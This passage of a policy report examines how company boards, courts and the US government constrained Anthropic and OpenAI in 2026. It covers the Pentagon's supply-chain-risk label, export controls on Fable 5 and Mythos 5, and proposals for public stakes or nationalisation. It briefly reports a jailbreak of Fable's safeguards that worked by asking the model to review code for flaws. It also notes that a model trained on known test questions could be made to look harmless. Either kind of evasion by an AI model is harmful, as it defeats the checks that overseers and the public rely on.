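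Outside shareholders can rarely force Anthropic to respect the Trust. To sue under the trust agreement, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the sale, the shares needed would be worth roughly $100 billion. The Trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's management on anything.

### OpenAI's foundation

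OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's reorganisation on conditions. In decisions about safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

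| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The Trust appoints four, the founders control three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| What the overseers can do | Replace most directors, and approve some risk reports | Replace any director, and halt a release |
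| Known interventions | None | Two formal requests to delay models |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, described the two delays when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had held up models at other times by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that an internal body can slow a frontier company down. It would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee had delayed, for how long and why. The testimony also doesn't show what would happen if management refused a request.

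There are reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, said that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and its members work part-time. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

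OpenAI's overseers also lost their only known open fight. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned four days after his firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about safety. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it could not run the company without the support of its employees and investors.

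### Employees who speak out

An employee who can't win an argument inside a company can still warn someone outside, but until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers reports to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. An engineer in another role who discovers a problem might have to rely on older, more general laws.

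These protections could have mattered in the months before the Hugging Face attack, because people inside OpenAI knew about the warning signs well before any regulator did. One OpenAI employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

### Whether companies face stronger limits than governments

The Internet Governance Project argues that markets constrain AI as they do any other industry. Customers punish weak products. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 partly because users disliked several of Anthropic's models, although its revenue still grew quickly. But customers can't punish flaws they don't notice, which is why the silently degraded answers were so troubling.

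Courts have limited both companies and the state. On 19 August 2026 Anthropic paid $450 million as part of a settlement with authors who had sued over its use of their books. Eight days later, a federal court ruled that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In both cases the injured party knew what had happened and could afford to go to court, but someone whose hospital closes after a cyberattack may not know what happened or be able to afford a lawsuit.

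Employees are a powerful but unpredictable check. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to help reinstate the chief executive after the board that was supposed to oversee him fired him. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares. Anthropic's employees could be in a similar position when they vote on a disputed director.

Even so, the claim that companies face stronger limits than governments is mostly right. In June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, and no AI company could do anything comparable to the US government. A company can also lose its customers to a rival within months, while a government keeps its powers at least until the next election.

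The limits on companies are weakest before they release a model. Customers have not seen it, rivals don't know what it can do, and courts have no case to hear. At that stage, restraint depends almost entirely on the company's own managers, overseers and staff.

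## How the US government has controlled AI companies without a new law

In 2026 the Trump administration gained substantial influence over frontier AI by using powers it already had. As a customer, the government can stop buying from a company and bar its contractors from using that company's products. As the enforcer of export law, it can require a licence before foreigners get access to a technology. The two main statutes date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and Congress designed neither for approving AI models. The administration used both statutes against Anthropic within four months.

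### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these two prohibitions from a court opinion in the case.

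In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The government did much more than end the contract. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government first acted, according to the Center for American Progress.

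### What the label does to a company

The designation exists to keep out products that an enemy might have tampered with. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, wrote that the government usually keeps it for foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). In its narrow form, the designation stops contractors from using the company's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. Contractors can still use the models for other work.

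Hegseth's wider ban would have done far more damage than the loss of the $200 million contract, which was worth about 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all defence contractors, so the ban, read literally, would have cut it off from the machines that run Claude. Lin thought the measures together would cripple the company, but she blocked them after a month, so her prediction was never tested.

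### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two separate procurement laws, and each has its own route to court, so Anthropic sued twice.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit appeals court, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
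| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In March Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on three grounds, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. The government had probably punished the company for speaking in public, which the First Amendment forbids. It had probably denied Anthropic a fair process, and it had skipped safeguards that Congress wrote into the statute. The department's own records helped Anthropic on the first ground, because they listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Lin said the official reasons were probably "pretextual" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

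By August the government had produced its full file on the decision. Lin said "the record is slim". She ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and amounted to unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The appeals court in Washington took a very different view of the same dispute. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao.

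The same two judges formed the majority in September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not do what the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depends largely on how broadly the court interprets "supply chain risk". If the term covers any supplier who might make a product behave in ways the customer does not want, it could cover any AI developer with firm views about how people should use its models. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for defining key terms from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic objects to the government having "virtually unchecked power" over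 contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

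### Whether a supplier may limit what the military does

Voters choose a president, Congress passes laws about war and surveillance, and judges interpret them, but a company's terms of use have no such backing. The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national emergency, S&P Global reported. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not sell the military something essential and then keep control over lawful uses of it.

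This worry is more serious for AI than for most weapons. A rifle maker can't change a rifle after delivery, but an AI developer decides what a model will refuse to do and may change that in the next version. Officers might discover a new refusal in the middle of an operation, so the department has good reason to test each version before installing it, and perhaps to choose another supplier. Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that developers can't physically withdraw what they have already deployed, so the danger lies mostly in later versions.

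The Pentagon's position is weak because it relies on the word "lawful". No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department can change its own policy limiting them. Federal agencies can often buy records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine these records into surveillance that legislators did not consider when they wrote the rules. Anthropic's two limits also covered the two most obvious ways a government could do without soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

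Still, a company's contract is a poor way to settle such a question. A supplier can drop its limits when it needs the money, and those limits protect the public only as long as other suppliers insist on them too. Congress could write limits that bind the government whichever company it buys from.

None of this helps the government defend the wider ban. As Lin wrote, if officials worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude". Removing the model from military systems addresses the danger that it will fail there. Barring an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office does not reduce that danger and makes sense mainly as a punishment. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, which would have respected the elected government's right to set military policy without a vendor's consent and left the vendor free to stay in business without the government's.

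### How purchasing puts pressure on the other companies

OpenAI, Google and other AI companies also learned from the dispute what could happen to them if they refused. Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* how an agency can make a voluntary scheme compulsory without a new law. The agency starts by giving higher scores to bidders that have let the government test their models. Companies that want the contracts then sign up for testing, and once most have, the agency can make it a condition of bidding.

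Cloud computing went through much the same process. FedRAMP, the federal program for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance to agencies. In practice, it became a requirement for selling to them, and Congress later put it into law.

Contract terms can bind companies that have never signed a contract with the government. In 2026 the Energy Department adopted a clause on "unbiased AI" that binds subcontractors at every level. A developer whose model is built into a contractor's software may have to meet the government's terms because its customer agreed to them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June went further in defence and intelligence, telling agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies.

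The strength of this pressure is disputed. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Samuel Roland doubted that losing federal business was much of a threat, because Anthropic had withstood it. Tillipman answered that every other company had agreed to the government's terms. Federal sales alone probably can't explain why they agreed, because those sales are small compared with what the leading developers earn elsewhere. Fear of a wider ban like Hegseth's is a better explanation, and the courts have only partly removed that threat.

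### The order of 2 June

The government began approving releases informally. In the spring Anthropic wanted to let more organisations use Mythos Preview, and the White House said no. Mowshowitz doubts that the White House had any legal power to object, but Anthropic complied. He cites Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, who warned that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal rules because they favour people with connections.

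Trump's Executive Order 14409 was supposed to put the arrangement on a regular footing. It told officials to design a process with three stages, all voluntary for the developer:

1. The developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which is for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
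3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order sets no deadline for public release, although many accounts describe the process as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer and the government could agree to restrict the model to those partners indefinitely. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order also doesn't specify what happens if testers find a problem on day 29 and the company disagrees with them.

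Section 3(c) of the order says only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department did not breach the text of the order when it demanded a licence from Anthropic ten days later, because it used another law. Section 5 also denies companies any right they could enforce in court.

The order moved the key decision from civilians to an intelligence agency. By May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models under agreements that the companies had announced. Tillipman would have left the public standards with CAISI and had the NSA supply classified details of the threat. Instead, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which also had a large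 part in the plan, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

The order improves on Biden's in one clear way, by setting out to build a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any workable system of mandatory review would need such a test.

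### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to a limited group.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either version without an individual licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone within hours.

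Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Lutnick had written that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might use the models, but did not explain how, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

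The controls came off in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the requirements later.
- On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and to work with the government on standards and future releases.
- On 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable 5. Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations at first, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

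Lutnick said the two sides had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He did not say publicly which interests he meant or what a model would have to do to satisfy them.

The order caused practical problems for the people it was meant to protect. CEPA, a research institute that works on relations with Europe, argues that it hurt defenders who were using the models to find flaws, angered European governments and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so it probably did more lasting damage to foreign customers' trust than to their security.

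### How an export law reached users inside the United States

American export rules cover information as well as goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

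Under the government's theory, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa would receive an export every time she used Fable. An American colleague would not, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them apart from users like her.

The department did not have to make a public rule first, because it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

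The hardest legal question is what Anthropic exports when someone uses its model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible answers. The table lists them alongside objections from the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

| What the export might be | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so users never receive them |
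| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreigners who receive those answers | Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Under past policy, using software remotely was not an export |

The letter depended on the last of the three readings, which is the weakest. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use cloud software was not an export, provided they did not receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January.

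The government's best answer is that access to Fable gives away some of the technology if a Chinese company can copy much of what Fable does by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out ordinary finished software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence services in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule might justify keeping Fable from Russian officers, but it doesn't seem to cover a Canadian law firm. His other authority, a power to set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better.

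On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. That removed most of the urgency, so the question may stay open until the government does something similar.

### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody has published

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it showed the model to officials. At their request, it gave the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working to release the model widely as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

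OpenAI waited 12 days, and Anthropic's models were under controls for 18. Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in Trump's order and far milder than what opponents of licensing feared. But in a single month the government had decided when two leading companies could release their products, and in OpenAI's case it issued no order that anyone could challenge.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would affect safety as well as diplomacy, because it would end checks like the one by Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

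### What is known about the danger

Mythos Preview prompted the June order, because an attacker with its hacking ability could freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals. Defenders have used Claude to find flaws, which shows that the ability is real. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how close anyone was to using it for an attack, because the NSA's test is classified and CAISI has stopped publishing.

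The danger that prompted the letter of 12 June is more doubtful. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, who had left the White House but gave the administration's side, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

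Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to such narrow jailbreaks, and argued that releases across the industry would practically stop if finding one were enough to recall a model.

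Both accounts could be partly true. A trick that finds small flaws in a test might find worse ones in a hospital's software, and officials may have known things they could not reveal. However, the government's behaviour fits Anthropic's account somewhat better. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, so an attacker could have switched to one of those.

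Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He referred to CAISI when members asked who had done the analysis. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Without the evaluation, nobody outside the government can check whether it supported a worldwide ban.

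### Whether this amounts to licensing

The phrase "de facto licensing" could be an exaggeration. Two companies delayed two releases for a few weeks, and one of them had agreed to. But at the same hearing, Kessler gave the critics strong evidence that the voluntary procedure is close to compulsory. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if companies don't follow the order's procedure.

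People who disagree about most AI policy have reached this conclusion. Dean Ball, who generally opposes AI regulation, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really created an involuntary approval system. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, asked whether the government now had a kill switch to use whenever someone found a vulnerability. The left-leaning Center for American Progress objected that Congress had never authorised such a system and that companies had no proper way to challenge a decision.

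The lack of an appeal is a bigger problem with the gentler methods than with the harsh ones. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Hegseth had signed a formal determination, and a judge blocked his wider ban within a month. Lutnick's letter also led to a lawsuit. OpenAI had nothing to sue over because it had agreed to a request. Its customers, who had to wait, had even less basis for a lawsuit. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release will rarely sue over a 12-day delay.

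Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family has invested in. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worries that officials could start by asking for safeguards against hacking and end up asking a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". He says China's registration rules grew in this way into a power to withhold approval because of a model's political answers.

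These are warnings about what could happen, and the evidence of actual favouritism is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the administration was still fighting the company in court. But officials also restricted GPT-5.6, which shows that they were not concerned only with Anthropic. They treated OpenAI more gently. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using, under threat of prosecution, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. The simplest explanation may be that the government handled its second case better than its first.

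Larger companies may not mind the system much. The Just Security essay on the order argues that the leading developers can help write the rules, choose trusted partners and gain a kind of official approval, while smaller companies struggle to become trusted partners. That would explain why Altman said the order "gets the balance right". It is a weaker explanation for what happened in June, when the government held back the two companies with the most to gain from such a partnership.

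### Whether the government had a better tool

The administration's defenders can argue that it faced a possible emergency and used the powers it had. An ordinary regulation requires public notice and time for comments, which can take many months, while an "is informed" letter takes effect the day it arrives. Congress had given no agency the power to suspend an AI model. The government also had little leverage left as a customer, because it was already trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process.

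The need for speed justifies acting on a Friday evening, but not the breadth of the order or the secrecy that followed. Lutnick could have controlled Fable alone, since the reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. He could have put an expiry date in the letter and told Anthropic exactly what to fix. After the first weekend, he could have published his reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

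Secrecy about the test questions is easier to defend. A company that knew them could train its model to look harmless on them, and attackers might learn something from them. But officials can keep the questions secret and still announce what the tests cover and what counts as passing. Tillipman suggests a published method, qualified outside testers and a confidential annex for details of the threat.

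The Commerce Department could do part of this under existing law. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a temporary category in the department's list of controlled items. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish a control in that category. Every developer would then know roughly which models were controlled before building one.

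## Public stakes, nationalisation and a single national AI project

In June 2026 the US government decided when two AI companies could sell their models, although it owned no part of either. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both proposed giving the public a share of the leading developers. Some people want the government to go further and take over the companies, or merge their frontier work into one national project. Supporters of a public stake mostly object to a few investors getting all the money, while supporters of nationalisation object to who runs the companies. Supporters of a single project want to stop developers racing one another.

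### Sanders's half share

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. His summary describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to any company with AI sales of at least $200 million a year, including companies that run data centres or make advanced robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them, so the public would own half of its AI business and none of the rest.

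Existing owners would keep their shares. American Action Forum's critical analysis *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to a public fund. The rule would also apply to later share sales, so a company that sold ten new shares to raise money would have to give the fund ten more. In effect, the public would get half of whatever new investors put in, which would make it much harder for a developer to pay for its next data centre.

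Seven commissioners would run the fund, with no more than four from any one party. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the public's shares and appoint directors to every company's board. According to American Action Forum, these directors would have to pursue the commission's goals, such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of the company's finances, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority. It would need other shareholders' support to pass one if everyone voted, but many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win.

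Each year the fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury for direct payments, health care, education and housing. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the spending could start with a payment of more than $1,000 to every American. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the summary gives no source for the cash. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before Anthropic's share sale, half of the company would be worth $750 billion. Five per cent of that is $37.5 billion, more than half of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. The fund would have to rely on more profitable companies, or sell shares and lose their votes.

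The companies would almost certainly sue if the government made them hand over new shares. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop. Calling the share transfer a tax might save it, because Congress has broad powers to tax, but a tax payable only in new shares looks much like the requirement to hand over raisins.

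Sanders says the public has a claim because AI models learned from books, songs and photographs made by millions of people. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders has a good argument for taxing AI companies, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be half or why it should come with voting rights.

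He justifies the votes by saying the public "must have the ability to slow it down". A commission with half the votes in every company could slow all of them without any agreement between competitors, which is what supporters of pacing need. American Action Forum sees this shared control as a danger to competition. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, and a common release schedule would probably break that rule. Congress would have to add a safety exception if it wanted the commission to set a pace.

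Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### Profits without votes, and votes without profits

Trump's version is much vaguer. In early June he told reporters that he had spoken to all the AI companies about giving "pieces" of them to the public. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, cites a report that Sam Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion.

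OpenAI's talks with the administration were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. No deal between the administration and a frontier developer is publicly known. OpenAI presented its offer as a way to share the gains from AI, but the offer was reported within a week of the government holding back GPT-5.6, so OpenAI also had an obvious reason to want the government's goodwill.

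The administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen other companies, and these give it different degrees of control. It owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware, but has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it holds a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. Outsiders cannot always tell how much control a stake gives. On 6 October Trump announced that taxpayers would get 40% of a new shipyard belonging to the defence company Anduril, but Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, could not establish whether the stake carried any say in the business.

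Suppose an AI company wants to release a model that its own tests have flagged as dangerous. It expects to make $10 billion from the release and to pay all of it to shareholders.

| Type of stake | What the public would earn from the release | Could the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares, without votes | $500 million | No |
| A golden share that covers releases | Nothing | Yes |
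| Half of the shares, with votes | $5 billion, or about $15 per person | Probably |

A government claim on an AI company's profits does not improve safety, and it gives the government a reason to allow a model's release. Axios made this point about OpenAI's offer, noting that the officials who decide whether to hold back a model would work for one of the company's shareholders. They might also treat OpenAI more leniently than a rival in which the government had no stake.

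In theory, the half share avoids this problem, because the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster as well as collecting the dividend, and a sensible owner would weigh both. The commissioners might not, because voters would notice a smaller cheque every year but rarely a disaster that a cautious vote had prevented. A golden share limited to dangerous releases would be a better way to pursue safety, and an ordinary tax or a non-voting stake would be enough to share the money.

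### The case for taking the companies over

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) for taking AI away from its present owners altogether. He starts from AI researchers' own warnings. If the researchers are right, a handful of billionaires control a weapon of mass destruction, and if they are exaggerating to attract investors, the billionaires are running a fraud. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but Ackerman considers either possibility a good reason for nationalisation.

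Many readers thought he was asking for a bailout. Some assumed he had in mind the nationalisations of the 1980s, when France paid shareholders generously. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied three days later that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over.

He had explained the method a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars. The government would wait until the AI boom collapsed and the companies asked for help. It could then pay them contract prices so low that they would nearly amount to confiscation, or put them into receivership, in which an appointed manager runs a failing business in place of its owners.

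The waiting matters because the law makes it very hard to seize a healthy company. Ackerman acknowledges that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and that Congress let the act's requisition power lapse a year later. Congress could restore that power, but the Constitution would still require fair payment. Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.35 trillion at the valuations above. A bankrupt developer would be cheap, but it might have lost its best staff and its lead.

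Ackerman hopes a left-wing government will use these powers on behalf of the public. But the Defense Production Act gives its powers to whoever is president, and a president whose government owned the developers would need far less cooperation from anyone else. Ackerman objects to AI "embedding itself within the Security State", and nationalisation could easily make that worse.

### The case against

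Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that competing companies discover what works by trying different things. Under state ownership, he says, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical methods to develop, and their mistakes would affect the whole industry. He would deal with the dangers through general regulation and broad taxes. American history gives him some support, since the federal government ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918 and raised charges before giving it back. But the Pentagon also paid for the network that became the internet, so government money and direction don't always stifle discovery. Thierer's argument is also about making better products, while Ackerman's is mostly about who should control dangerous ones.

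David Sacks is more worried about control of information. In a post on 5 June, which Ma quotes, he said he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public. He opposed it because he thought companies and the government were already merging and that nationalisation would speed this up. He wrote that government-owned AI would "curate reality" as well as moderate what people post, and that officials could make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

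A government can get much the same result without owning AI companies by pressuring them, so his warning also applies to the administration's controls on releases.

The most practical objection to nationalisation is that an AI company depends on a small number of researchers who can leave, whereas a steel mill still works after the government seizes it. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, makes this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. There is no fixed recipe for a leading model, much of the skill is unwritten, and many of the best researchers are already rich enough to quit on principle. Meta paid some of its recruits tens of millions of dollars and still did not catch up.

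He imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its objections to military work. The staff comply, but work more slowly. A few senior people leave, investors take fright, and the company can't pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for seats on the board, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

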